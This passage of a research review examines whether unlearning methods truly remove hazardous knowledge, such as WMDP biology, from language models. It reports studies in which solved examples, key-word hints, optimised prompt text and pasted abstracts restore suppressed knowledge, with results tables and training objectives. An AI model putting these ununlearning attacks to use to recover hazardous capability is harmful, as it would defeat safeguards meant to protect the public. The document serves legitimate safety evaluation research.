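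The idea of relearning from context is older than these tests. Pan and Wang credit Lynch and colleagues (2024) with showing that a small amount of data in the prompt can restore unlearned knowledge. They cite Doshi and Stickland (2024) as showing that related material from outside the forget set can also restore it.

### Examples that mostly recover nothing

Diamant and colleagues found much less recovery. Their benchmark, WMDP++, adds solved questions, attacks and a set of harmless expert questions to WMDP. They tested RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. SimNPO simplifies NPO by dropping the comparison with the original model, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each unlearning step that would interfere with the retain set.

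The example questions came from three sources, some more closely related to the removed material than others. The most closely related were other hazardous-biology questions from WMDP. The second source was a set of 100 harmless questions on neighbouring topics, which GPT-5.2 wrote to match the technical depth of the hazardous ones. The least related were high-school and college biology questions from MMLU. The scores below are for the hazardous-biology questions.

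| Model | No examples | Hazardous biology | Harmless neighbouring | Ordinary biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 65.9 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6 | 39.7 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 28.6 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 26.7 |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2 | 29.6 | 34.3 | 39.1 |

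Llama's accuracy after each of the four other methods stayed between 24% and 27% with examples of any kind. The exception was Zephyr after ELM, which regained about three quarters of the accuracy it had lost to unlearning when given ordinary biology examples, although the same examples slightly lowered the original model's score.

The examples most distant from the questions helped the model most, and those from the hazardous set, which are closest to the questions, helped least. If the examples had worked by supplying knowledge, the closest ones should have helped most. More likely, they reactivated knowledge the model still had, with ordinary biology prompting it to answer biology questions normally and hazardous wording keeping the learned suppression active. The Llama version shows the same order with a much smaller effect.

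ELM had also damaged Zephyr's general knowledge of biology, lowering its score on the school and college questions from 72.0% to 46.3%. Much of what the model recovered may therefore be general biology. On the harmless neighbouring questions, its score rose from 28% to 77% with hazardous examples and to 93% with harmless ones, close to the original model's 98%. Five or ten solved questions could not have supplied that much biology, so most of it must have survived in the weights.

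*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reaches a similar view of ELM. It attributes ELM's weakness to output suppression, which a changed prompt can bypass. RMU resisted the prompt attacks better but produced inconsistently formatted answers. TAR, which trains a model to resist later tampering, also resisted them but scored lower on a short version of MMLU.

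### Erased or broken?

The methods that resisted the examples also did badly on harmless questions. On the neighbouring biology questions, every method except ELM scored 25% or 26% when examples preceded the question, while the original models scored between 98% and 100%. Only language models checked these questions for accuracy and safety, because expert review would have taken too long, but a few faulty questions could not explain a drop of more than 70 points.

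The clearest evidence that this isn't erasure comes from Zephyr after SimNPO, which answered 67% of the harmless questions correctly without examples and 25% with them. Examples in a prompt cannot delete anything from the weights, so the knowledge was still there when the model failed. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions also fell, from 45.6% to about 27%. A low score with examples in the prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

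On the 100 harmless questions, the models treated with methods other than ELM probably gave the same letter every time, and the right answers were probably spread evenly over the four letters. These models scored exactly 25 in 14 of their 16 results and 26 in the other two, whereas a model that guessed at random would typically score several points above or below 25. On the hazardous questions, a score of 24.67% also recurs for different methods and prompts, in the results of both Diamant and colleagues and Pan and Wang.

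Both groups scored answers by checking which of the four letters had the highest probability. This method always produces a letter, even from a model that would otherwise write gibberish, so a broken model can get the same score as one that works but lacks the knowledge.

Pan and Wang found that asking an RMU model about hazardous topics can impair its later answers on unrelated subjects. After five questions on hazardous biology, the Llama version's score on MMLU, which covers subjects from history to mathematics, fell from 55.2% to 23.0%. After five sociology questions, it rose to 60.9%. The model had kept its general knowledge, but the forbidden material in the context stopped it from using that knowledge. Someone who asked about a dangerous virus and then about the French Revolution might get nonsense in both answers.

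Another attack by Diamant and colleagues confirms that a model can still hold removed knowledge even when worked examples fail to bring it back. Using access to the weights, they optimised a single passage of text and put it in front of every question. The passage could not contain the answers to all the questions, yet it raised the score of Llama unlearned with OrthoGrad from 27.4% to 62.5%, and of Llama unlearned with SimNPO from 26.1% to 60.1%. The original model scored 69.1%. With worked examples, both unlearned models had scored about 25%.

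RMU on Llama also withstood this attack, scoring only 28.1%. That is consistent with real removal, but the model had lost a third of its MMLU score and answered only 26% of the harmless neighbouring questions even without examples. RMU did far less general damage to Zephyr, where the optimised text raised the score from 31.7% to 36.4%. This is the best result in these experiments for a model that remained generally useful, although Zephyr also answered fewer than half of the harmless neighbouring questions.

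A broken model gives an attacker no help while it stays broken, so a developer concerned only with misuse might accept one. But it also cannot answer a biologist's harmless questions, and another prompt may undo the damage, as the optimised text did for OrthoGrad and SimNPO.

### Emphasising words already in the question

Some hints add no facts and only direct the model to certain words in the question, as in the key-word attack that Qian and colleagues used. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025, *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*) had tried this earlier with six unlearning methods, on questions about news articles, the Harry Potter books and WMDP biology. They took the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning and wrongly afterwards, and counted how many it answered correctly with the hint.

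| Material | Emphasis on key words | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| News | 51.2% | 33.8% |
| Books | 30.7% | 15.3% |
| WMDP biology | 54.4% | 31.3% |

The comparison in the last column uses several answers drawn at random from the model instead of only the most probable one. This detects knowledge that unlearning has made less likely, but not impossible, to appear in an answer. Emphasis recovered more, even though it used only the model's most probable answer.

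The researchers had reason to expect this, because unlearning seems to have weakened the link between the question and the answer without necessarily deleting the answer. They measured how much each word in a question supported the answer by removing the word and seeing how much less probable the answer became. On the news questions that an unlearned model still answered correctly, the important words matched those from before unlearning in 69.6% of cases. On the questions it now got wrong, they matched in only 35.4%. One of these questions was about the pay rise Scottish nurses accepted in 2023. The original model answered 6.5%, relying on words such as "rise" and "Scotland", while the unlearned model relied on other words and answered 7%.

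The news result is fairly good evidence of reactivation, because a lucky guess rarely produces the right name or figure. The WMDP result is weaker evidence, because the researchers tried different combinations of key words for each question, which gave the model repeated chances to guess the right one of four options. Three independent random guesses include the right answer with probability $1-0.75^3$, or about 58%. RMU's recovery rate was 63.4% on WMDP but only 9.5% on news, which suggests that the multiple-choice format inflated the WMDP rate.

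The key words also came from the model as it was before unlearning, which an outside attacker would seldom have. An attacker could still guess the key words, since most questions have only a few.

The effect of hints with more content is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues' unlearning method rewarded the model for readable answers that did not reveal the algorithm, so the model may have learned to withhold the algorithm without forgetting it. Their hints could have helped the model recall knowledge it still had, or helped it rederive the algorithm.

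### Descriptions of a person in a picture

The same problem arises in models that process images. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures, unable to name three celebrities from photographs but still able to name seven others. They then put a short description of the person, without the name, before the question. They described the football manager Alex Ferguson roughly as an experienced coach of competitive teams. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the model named the right person.

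| Method | Removed people | Removed, with description | Kept people | Kept, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.3 | 89.7 | 81.1 | 95.0 |
| RMU | 46.0 | 79.3 | 40.6 | 79.9 |
| SLUG | 4.3 | 32.7 | 21.3 | 57.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Mmunlearner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.9 | 96.7 |
| HFRU | 0.3 | 0.3 | 99.1 | 99.9 |

The description raised recognition of removed people by 33 points after RMU and by 28 after SLUG, which changes only selected parameters, compared with 12 in the original model. These larger gains suggest that some of the association between face and name had survived. But both methods had also damaged recognition of people the model was supposed to keep, and for those people the description raised recognition even more, by 39 points after RMU and 37 after SLUG. The descriptions therefore seem to have helped the weakened models recognize people in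 general, not specifically the people they had unlearned.

A description also reduces the number of plausible answers. A model that has never seen Ferguson's face might name him after reading about a veteran football coach because he is one of the most famous. To distinguish such a guess from reactivation, the researchers would have needed to give the model the description with no photograph, or with a photograph of somebody else.

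NPO looks perfectly robust in the table only because the model could no longer name anybody. Models treated with HFRU and Mmunlearner resisted the descriptions and still recognised the people they were meant to keep. HFRU changes only the part of the model that processes the image, and Mmunlearner changes a selected subset of the parameters. These results are a counterexample to the idea that every method must either leave removed knowledge recoverable or damage what the model should keep. The evidence is limited, because the test used three faces on one small model and HFRU is the researchers' own method. Nobody has shown the same for hazardous knowledge in a text model, where the removed subject overlaps far more with what the model should keep.

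### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between Pan and Wang's results and those of Diamant and colleagues disappears when we compare similar prompts. Both groups used the publicly released RMU version of Zephyr. With hazardous-biology examples in open form, its score fell from 31.0% to 26.0% in one study and from 31.7% to 24.9% in the other. Pan and Wang's large recoveries came from telling a model about its errors or asking it to reconsider, neither of which Diamant and colleagues tested.

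Prompt format may explain another part of the difference. In Diamant and colleagues' published sample prompt, the examples have phrases as answers and no options, but the final question asks for a letter from four options. Pan and Wang's open-form examples are similar, and their NPO models also stayed near chance with them. When the examples had lettered options, their Zephyr model after NPO with retain-set training reached 37.9%, compared with 24.9% in open form. Lettered examples might therefore have recovered more on WMDP++. Format can't be the whole explanation, because Zephyr after ELM recovered strongly without lettered examples.

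Developers can apply the same unlearning method at different strengths. On Llama, Diamant and colleagues' version of NPO still scored 49% on MMLU, while Pan and Wang's versions scored about 30% or less. Pan and Wang also varied the strength directly by changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With stronger unlearning, follow-up questions and conversations recovered less knowledge. The models also responded less to any correction, until they almost never changed an answer.

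Zhang and colleagues saved each model at five stages of training and saw the same trade-off. With NPO plus a penalty for departing from the original predictions, many answers were recoverable at first and many were nonsensical by the end. Only an intermediate stage offered a partial compromise. Researchers who test an early stage will therefore find that hints work, but if they test a late one they may conclude that the knowledge is gone.

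Finally, multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise an answer, which is easier than producing it. Llama scored 52.8% after it was asked to reconsider, so it could often pick the right option from four, but it might not have been able to write that answer without seeing the options, or explain it to someone who wanted to use it.

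## Can a model use the removed text when the prompt contains it?

A model that never learned a subject can usually answer questions about it once the prompt contains the relevant text. Some unlearning methods leave a model able to use that text almost as well as the original model did, while others make it produce gibberish even though the answer is in the prompt.

### Models that never learned the subject

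In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on topics related to biological weapons. All the models had the same architecture, settings and number of training tokens (550 billion), so any difference between them should come from the data. Experiments on WMDP usually lack such a comparison.

The researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The strict filter drops every document that contains two or more of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The milder filter differs only in the final stage, where a small classifier restores the flagged documents it rates as harmless.

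They also applied circuit breaking to some models by training small additions to the weights at six layers. A few models also received latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to draw out unwanted answers, then trains the model not to give them.

The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists closed-book scores, shown here as percentages. The first column uses WMDP biology questions with the four options in the prompt, after the researchers dropped 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For the second column, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrected for length, without listing the options in the prompt. Chance is 25% in both columns.

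| Model | Options shown | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strict filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Milder filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 |
| Milder filter, circuit breaking | 25.5 | 26.8 | 41.5 |

The filtered models score about as well as random guessing when the answer options are hidden. They still score nine or ten points above chance when the options are shown, probably because comparing the options helps even a model that lacks the knowledge. WMDP allows such shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of biology questions.

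These scores of about 35% suggest that an unlearned model scoring 25% has lost more than what it learned from the hazardous papers. Some of what hints or follow-up questions recover may therefore be knowledge or skill that filtering would have left in place.

### Questions with and without the abstract

For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from WMDP's hazardous-biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about them. Each question had to have one right answer that an expert would know without the abstract. It also had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The researchers tested the models on the resulting 1,000 questions with and without the abstracts.

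Without the abstract, the filtered models scored close to chance, so the questions themselves revealed little about the answers. With it, they did much better and came close to the unfiltered model, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the same experiments. This is good evidence that a model with almost no knowledge of a subject in its weights can still use text about it supplied in the prompt.

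The filtered models still scored slightly below the unfiltered one. EleutherAI suggests that a model may perform best when it combines the abstract with knowledge in its weights, which only the unfiltered model had. The filtered models may also have processed the abstracts less well because they were trained on fewer texts with the same vocabulary.

The models had still seen some of that vocabulary, since documents with only one listed term stayed in the training data. A language model can learn a surprising amount from such limited exposure. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, trained on English documents containing occasional French phrases, could produce some basic French when given suitable prompts.

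A finer filter might therefore affect reading more. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens from medical text and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One version keeps the medical words in the input but does not train the model to predict them, and the other replaces them with a placeholder. They note that the first may still let the model form useful representations of the words, while the second makes the surrounding text less coherent.

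With placeholders, their largest model predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered out, the fraction was about 1/30. The model has the earlier part of each article in its context when it makes these predictions, so token filtering may weaken reading as well as recall. This is only weak evidence, because predicting the next word of an article is a different skill from answering a question about it, and the filter acts directly on the words that the measurement counts.

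Circuit breaking had a much clearer effect on reading. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to the filtered models, the models did far worse on the open-book questions, although the abstract still contained the answer. EleutherAI explains that circuit breakers disrupt the model whenever it processes the hazardous subject, and an abstract in the prompt is enough to trigger this. The models still worked in general, since circuit breaking lowered the mildly filtered model's MMLU score by only about three points. But every open-book question concerned a biological threat, so the test does not show whether these models could still use a harmless biology abstract.

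### From answering questions to carrying out a task

A good open-book score shows that a model can find a fact in a short passage and match it to one of four options. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so anyone who could paste the abstract into the prompt could have answered them without the model.

A practical task is harder than answering a question whose answer appears in a single abstract, because the user has to know which documents to supply, and the model has to combine them, notice where they conflict and fill in steps that their writers left out. If something fails, the model has to work out why. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that WMDP tests factual knowledge, whereas real misuse may also require skills such as using tools or interpreting images.

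The models would probably have failed a longer test on any subject. EleutherAI warns in the model card that they do not follow user instructions and often repeat themselves, because they were not trained further to act as assistants. The experiment therefore cannot show that filtering prevents a capable model from doing useful work with supplied documents.

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm experiments are closer to a real task, because the model had to write a working program. Their mixed results with step-by-step explanations suggest that text in the prompt can replace only some of the missing knowledge, even when the model has kept most of its skill in the field.

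A more demanding version of the biology test would give filtered and unfiltered models the same harmless documents and a task that the documents only partly explain. If the filtered models did much worse, reading would be a poor substitute for training on the subject. The models' nearly equal open-book scores do not rule this out, because those questions required little background knowledge. Researchers could also use the same models to test derivation from a definition alone directly. EleutherAI has published 18 models from the project, though other researchers would probably have to train them to follow instructions before running these tests.

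### Models that learned the facts and then unlearned them

Peng and colleagues tested the other kind of removal. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B models trained on TOFU's 200 invented authors and made them unlearn 10 of the authors. They then asked about those 10 with and without the benchmark's answer in the prompt. When they included the answer, they told the model to base its response on it.

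Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked each answer right or wrong. Its marks matched a human's on 97.5% of the 120 answers that both marked. The main comparison covered gradient ascent, gradient difference, direct preference optimisation (DPO), NPO, RMU and UNDIAL. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent, and DPO trains the model to prefer one answer over another. Later tests on Gemma added SimNPO and PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem.

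The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the removed authors. The last column is TOFU's score, from 0 to 1, for everything the model was supposed to keep. The table omits gradient ascent because it destroyed nearly all of that knowledge.

| Model and method | Without passage | With passage | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, gradient difference | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, PDU | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
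| Gemma, RMU | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, DPO | 13.5 | 55.5 | 0.48 |
| Gemma, NPO | 19 | 81 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 37.5 | 94 | 0.58 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 39 | 82 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0 | 5 | 0.59 |
| Qwen, NPO | 14 | 84 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 38 | 97 | 0.60 |

The losses that Peng and colleagues report imply that both original models scored about 97% when the prompt contained the passage. RMU removed almost all of that ability from both models, so a user who pasted in one of the removed profiles would find that the model could not use it. RMU also preserved other knowledge as well as any method in the table, so it looks like the best method by the usual measures, which cover only recall and other knowledge.

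The methods failed in different ways. In one passage, a fictional author named Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. After NPO, Gemma answered fluently that she grew up in Tokyo. After UNDIAL, it named Karachi but invented a profession for her mother. After RMU, it only repeated fragments of words.

Scores with a passage can include some recall from the model's weights. After UNDIAL, Gemma could still answer 39% of the questions without a passage, so part of its 82% score with one may come from recall. Peng and colleagues also found that UNDIAL's models recalled more about the removed authors than a model trained only on the other authors, which means they had not forgotten enough.

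In this table, the methods that erased recall completely also left models unable to answer from a passage in the prompt, and the two that left the most recall let them do so fairly well. However, a model can lose recall of a fact and still read it in the prompt. In a test on PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts between companies, UNDIAL reduced recall of one group of contracts to zero, but the model still answered 90% of the questions when given the passage. After RMU, it answered none of them. The PISTOL scores are all multiples of five points, which suggests only about 20 questions per group, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

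The pattern also held when the researchers removed 2 or 20 TOFU authors from Gemma instead of 10. The largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters, so the same methods might affect a much larger model differently. Qwen used text in the prompt better than Gemma did after each of the three methods that the table reports for both, but the two models belong to different families, so size may not be the reason.

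### Why removing recall can block reading

A language model uses the same weights to read a prompt and to produce an answer. Unlearning changes those weights to stop the model from recalling a fact. The usual training doesn't teach the model that it may still use the fact when the prompt contains it.

RMU shows the problem most directly. Let $h^w(x)$ be the activations that a model with weights $w$ computes for text $x$ at the chosen layer, and $h^{\mathrm{orig}}(x)$ those of the original model. RMU lowers

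$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in S_f}\left\|h^w(x)-s\,u\right\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in S_r}\left\|h^w(x)-h^{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\right\|^2.$$

Here $S_f$ is the forget set, $S_r$ is the retain set, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $s$ is a constant that sets the size of the activations, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the second part. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the texts in a set. The first part moves the forget set's activations towards $s\,u$, and the second keeps the retain set's activations where they were.

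Suppose the forget set contains the profile of Tomas Verhelling, the invented author from Ghent. After training, text about him produces activations close to the random direction. If a user pastes in "Tomas Verhelling was born in Ghent", the sentence produces the same distorted activations. The later layers receive little usable information about Verhelling or Ghent, so they cannot copy the city into the answer.

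NPO instead acts on the output, lowering the probability of "Ghent" after the question about Verhelling's birthplace. The passage in the prompt supports "Ghent", but training has weakened that answer to the question whether it comes from the passage or from the model's weights. If "Ghent" was a very likely answer before unlearning, the model may fluently name another city, much as Gemma did with Tokyo. Gradient difference also penalises the answer, but its penalty, unlike NPO's, doesn't weaken as the answer becomes less likely, so it can damage the model's internal representation of the answer's words.

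Peng and colleagues think UNDIAL interferes less with reading the prompt because it does not simply penalise the old answer. RMU's fragments and NPO's wrong facts in normal sentences fit this explanation. However, they do not trace the damage inside the models and leave a fuller theoretical analysis to later work.

The same explanation accounts for the difference between filtering and circuit breaking in the biology test. Filtering leaves out examples but never trains the model against the subject, so a hazardous abstract is unfamiliar text to the model. Circuit breaking, like RMU, trains the model to process such text abnormally. The comparison is inexact, because one test used letters and the other used written answers, and neither group ran the other's method. But in both tests, activation methods kept the model from using the text in its prompt.

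Models treated with RMU or circuit breaking were less able to use supplied text than models trained on filtered data, even though filtering comes closer to producing a model that never saw the material. This contradicts Shumailov and colleagues' claim that imperfect unlearning can only make ununlearning easier. Even exact unlearning would therefore not be enough for a developer who wants a model that cannot use text about a subject in its prompt.

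### Training a model to forget a fact but still read it

Most unlearning methods combine a forget term with a retain term. Peng and colleagues add a context term, which protects the model's answers when the prompt contains the removed information. Their full objective is

$$J(w)=-\lambda_f L_f(S_f,w)+\lambda_r L_r(S_r,w)+\lambda_c\, C(S_f^{\mathrm{ctx}},w).$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce $J$. $L_f$ is the model's error on the forget set $S_f$, which training raises because of the minus sign. $L_r$ is its error on the retain set $S_r$, which training lowers. $S_f^{\mathrm{ctx}}$ contains the forget-set questions together with passages that answer them, and $C$ measures how far the model's answers to these differ from the original model's. The positive constants $\lambda_f$, $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_c$ control how much each term counts. The formula is schematic because each method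 has its own forget term. In RMU, for example, the forget term is the distance from the random direction, which training lowers.

The context term is

$$C(S_f^{\mathrm{ctx}},w)=\frac{1}{|S_f^{\mathrm{ctx}}|}\sum_{(q,a,c)\in S_f^{\mathrm{ctx}}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(\cdot|q,c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{orig}}(\cdot|q,c)\big).$$

Each example consists of a question $q$, its answer $a$ and a passage $c$, and $|S_f^{\mathrm{ctx}}|$ is the number of examples. The probabilities that the current model gives to possible next tokens are $p_w$, and those from a frozen copy of the original model are $p_{\mathrm{orig}}$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $r$:

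$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{r_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that, given a passage saying Verhelling was born in Ghent, the original model gives "Ghent" a probability of 0.9 and "Bruges" 0.1. If unlearning has reversed these numbers, the divergence is about 1.76 with natural logarithms. If the current model gives 0.85 and 0.15, it is only about 0.01. The penalty is greatest when the current model gives a high probability to a word that the original model gave a very low one, as when it outputs a city that the passage does not mention.

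The KL expression does not include the answer $a$, so the model learns to respond to the passage as the original would, including the original's mistakes. Peng and colleagues chose this target to undo the side effect of unlearning, not to make the model better at reading passages than it was before unlearning. The frozen copy needs no training, and a developer can compute its probabilities once and store them.

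The next table shows the results after they added the context term.

| Model and method | Without passage | With passage | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, gradient difference | 0 | 94.5 | 0.49 |
| Gemma, PDU | 0 | 97.5 | 0.55 |
| Gemma, RMU | 1 | 99 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, DPO | 19 | 85.5 | 0.48 |
| Gemma, NPO | 25 | 98 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 35.5 | 97 | 0.58 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 38 | 98 | 0.55 |
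| Qwen, RMU | 1 | 97 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, NPO | 20 | 95 | 0.61 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 39 | 98 | 0.61 |

RMU is the clearest example of a model losing knowledge from its weights but still being able to use it when the prompt contains it. After RMU, Gemma answered 1% of the questions correctly from its weights and 99% when given the passage. Scores on other knowledge fell by only 0.03 points for Gemma and 0.02 for Qwen.

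Recall without a passage rose more for NPO, by six points on both models. Peng and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda_c$ for each method and allowed up to six points of extra recall when choosing among them, so NPO reached that limit. They report that most values of $\lambda_c$ gave similar results. A developer who cared more about forgetting could choose a lower value, but the model would then be somewhat worse at using a passage in the prompt.

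The near-perfect scores also come from a favourable test. Its questions and passages belong to the same forget set that the context term uses in training, and each passage states the answer in about a sentence. On one question, the repaired RMU model also handled a paraphrase and a passage that required a simple inference. But its average on Gemma fell to 60.5% when the evidence came in longer, noisier paragraphs. The context term therefore best restores the model's ability to use a passage when that passage resembles those in training.

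The standard RMU model also failed on the paraphrase and the inference, so its failure was not limited to one exact sentence. But both versions kept the author's name, so they do not show whether a user could get around the block by renaming the author, as Shumailov and colleagues imagined for a forbidden device.

### A repair that also restores the attack

Peng and colleagues designed the context term for harmless but protected material, such as personal records or chapters of a copyrighted book. A model that scores 99% with the passage and 1% without it is almost ideal for someone who pastes in their own records.

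If the forget set contained hazardous biology, the same scores would be a failure for the developer, because a user with the right passage could make the model answer as though nothing had been removed. Both cases meet the definition of ununlearning. The context term does not distinguish between them because it depends only on a question, a passage and the original model's response, not on the user's purpose.

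The context term applies only to the examples the developer puts into $S_f^{\mathrm{ctx}}$, so a developer could in principle include personal records, leave out hazardous papers, and apply RMU or circuit breaking to the papers instead. Neither experiment tests this combination. Hazardous papers should be easier to separate from personal records, which have little to do with virology, than from vaccine research, which shares much of their vocabulary. A model that cannot read hazardous papers may therefore also struggle with vaccine research.

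O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the ability to read removed material could be useful in closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The developer could filter hazardous knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users may connect to the model. A vaccine researcher would then get help that an anonymous user would not. But an anonymous user who already has a paper could still paste it into the prompt, and the filtered model would probably be able to read it.

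## Does a longer context window make the attack stronger?

A longer context window lets a user supply more text, but the experiments so far do not show that extra length by itself restores more removed knowledge. How much the extra length helps depends on how much text the removed knowledge takes up, and on whether the model can find the relevant parts of a long prompt, combine them and apply them to a task.

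### How much of a removed subject fits?

The forget set behind WMDP's hazardous-biology questions covers a whole research field. O'Brien and colleagues give its size as 24,453 documents, and when they fine-tuned models on it, two passes came to 305 million tokens. One pass is therefore about 152.5 million tokens, or roughly 6,200 per document. A window of one million tokens would hold

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{6{,}200}\approx 160$$

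average documents, which is less than 1% of the set.

This estimate is rough because documents differ in length, models split text into tokens differently, and the question and answer also need room. But the window would have to be about 150 times larger to hold the whole set, so a better estimate would not change the conclusion.

A user rarely needs the whole set, though. In the open-book biology test, the answer to each question was in a single abstract. If an abstract takes about 300 tokens, a million-token window holds about 3,300 of them, roughly one for every seven documents in the set. A user who knows which abstract to paste in needs only a very small window, while one who doesn't know and fills the window with 160 full documents chosen at random has less than a 1% chance of including the right one. For a whole field, then, choosing the right documents matters more than the size of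 the window, whether a person or a search tool does the choosing.

Even in training, a large volume of text alone did little to teach the filtered models the subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that these models substantially resisted fine-tuning on all 305 million tokens, but one relevant abstract in the prompt was usually enough for them to answer a question about it. The comparison is loose because the fine-tuned models had to answer general questions about the subject, while the models given an abstract only had to read it.

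When the removed material is small, a user hardly needs to choose which parts of it to put in the prompt. TOFU's twenty question-answer pairs about an author probably total little more than a thousand tokens, which fit in almost any context window. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, at three quarters of a word per token, so a user with a million-token window can paste in the whole book and ask about any chapter. The seven Harry Potter novels, which several unlearning experiments use as their forget set, total about 1.1 million words and would not fit in that window.

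Long prompts also cost more. Developers who sell access to a model usually charge by the token, and each request has to include the context again. Asking the 1,000 open-book questions one at a time with a full million-token window would mean processing a billion tokens. Selecting only the relevant abstract for each question would reduce the total to about 300,000 tokens, plus the questions themselves. Some developers charge less for repeated text, but using the full window would still cost more.

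### More examples

Diamant and colleagues ran the most direct test of context length on unlearned models, varying the number of solved example questions before each WMDP question. For every unlearning method except ELM, accuracy stayed flat as they added examples. With ELM, accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, then dropped slightly at the highest counts.

The flat curves are good evidence that adding examples is a poor attack on these models. They are weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because adding examples also made most of these models fail on harmless questions.

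The choice of words mattered far more than the amount of text. The researchers' optimised text recovered far more knowledge from some of these models than solved questions did, and it could be as short as 100 tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar attack, with 16 solved questions in the prompt, on models that had never learned the subject because it was filtered out of their training data. These models resisted the attack well, especially when the prompt did not list the answer options. We would expect this if examples mainly work by reactivating knowledge, because a filtered model has little to reactivate.

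Neither test comes close to filling a modern context window. Llama-3-8B can process only about 8,000 tokens, so its curve ends long before prompts reach thousands of examples. Researchers call prompting on that scale many-shot in-context learning (Agarwal, Singh et al., 2024). It might teach an unlearned model a skill that follows a pattern, such as translating into an invented code, because each example adds evidence about the pattern. It would help less with separate facts, unless the examples included the facts the user wanted.

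### Longer and noisier passages

When the prompt contains text about the removed subject instead of solved questions, the model has to find the relevant fact in that text. Peng and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B-IT with a harder version of their TOFU test. They used GPT-4o-mini to expand each short answer into a paragraph with redundant or made-up details.

One of these paragraphs was about the invented author Hina Ameen. It described her publications on sediments, a book about the layers of the Earth and her skill at analysing minerals, but it never named her genre, so the model had to infer the fact to be recovered, that she writes mainly about geology.

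The table gives the percentage of correct answers with these paragraphs, for the ordinary methods and for the versions trained with the context term.

| Method | Ordinary version | With context term |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.0 | 60.5 |
| NPO | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| UNDIAL | 69.5 | 86.5 |

RMU with the context term had scored 99% on the short passages, almost 40 points higher than on the paragraphs. Some of that drop may come from the paragraphs themselves, because GPT-4o-mini could have stated the relevant fact too vaguely or left it out. The results do not include the original model's score on the same paragraphs, which would show how many of the questions were still answerable.

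Peng and colleagues also put between one and five false statements next to the true one. They took all of the false statements from TOFU's wrong answers, which are worded similarly to the right answer. The table again shows the percentage of correct answers. The first row gives the expected score from picking one of the statements at random.

| Model | 1 false | 2 false | 3 false | 4 false | 5 false |
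|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 50 | 33 | 25 | 20 | 17 |
| RMU | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RMU, context term | 65 | 54 | 45 | 36 | 34.5 |
| NPO | 57.5 | 62 | 59.5 | 56 | 57.5 |
| NPO, context term | 65 | 67 | 60.5 | 62 | 62 |
| UNDIAL | 60 | 61 | 63 | 61 | 59.5 |
| UNDIAL, context term | 84.5 | 87.5 | 86 | 80 | 81.5 |

RMU with the context term lost almost half its accuracy as the number of false statements increased, while the other models lost much less, probably because they still remembered more. Without any passage, the versions with the context term answered 3% of the questions correctly after RMU, 25.5% after NPO and 35.5% after UNDIAL, and their scores with five false statements follow the same order. Partial memory of an author can help a model decide which statement is true. Without it, the model has to rely on the text, which may not show which statement to believe.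 Three methods are too few to establish this explanation, but if it is correct, thorough removal makes a model more dependent on the quality of the text the user supplies.

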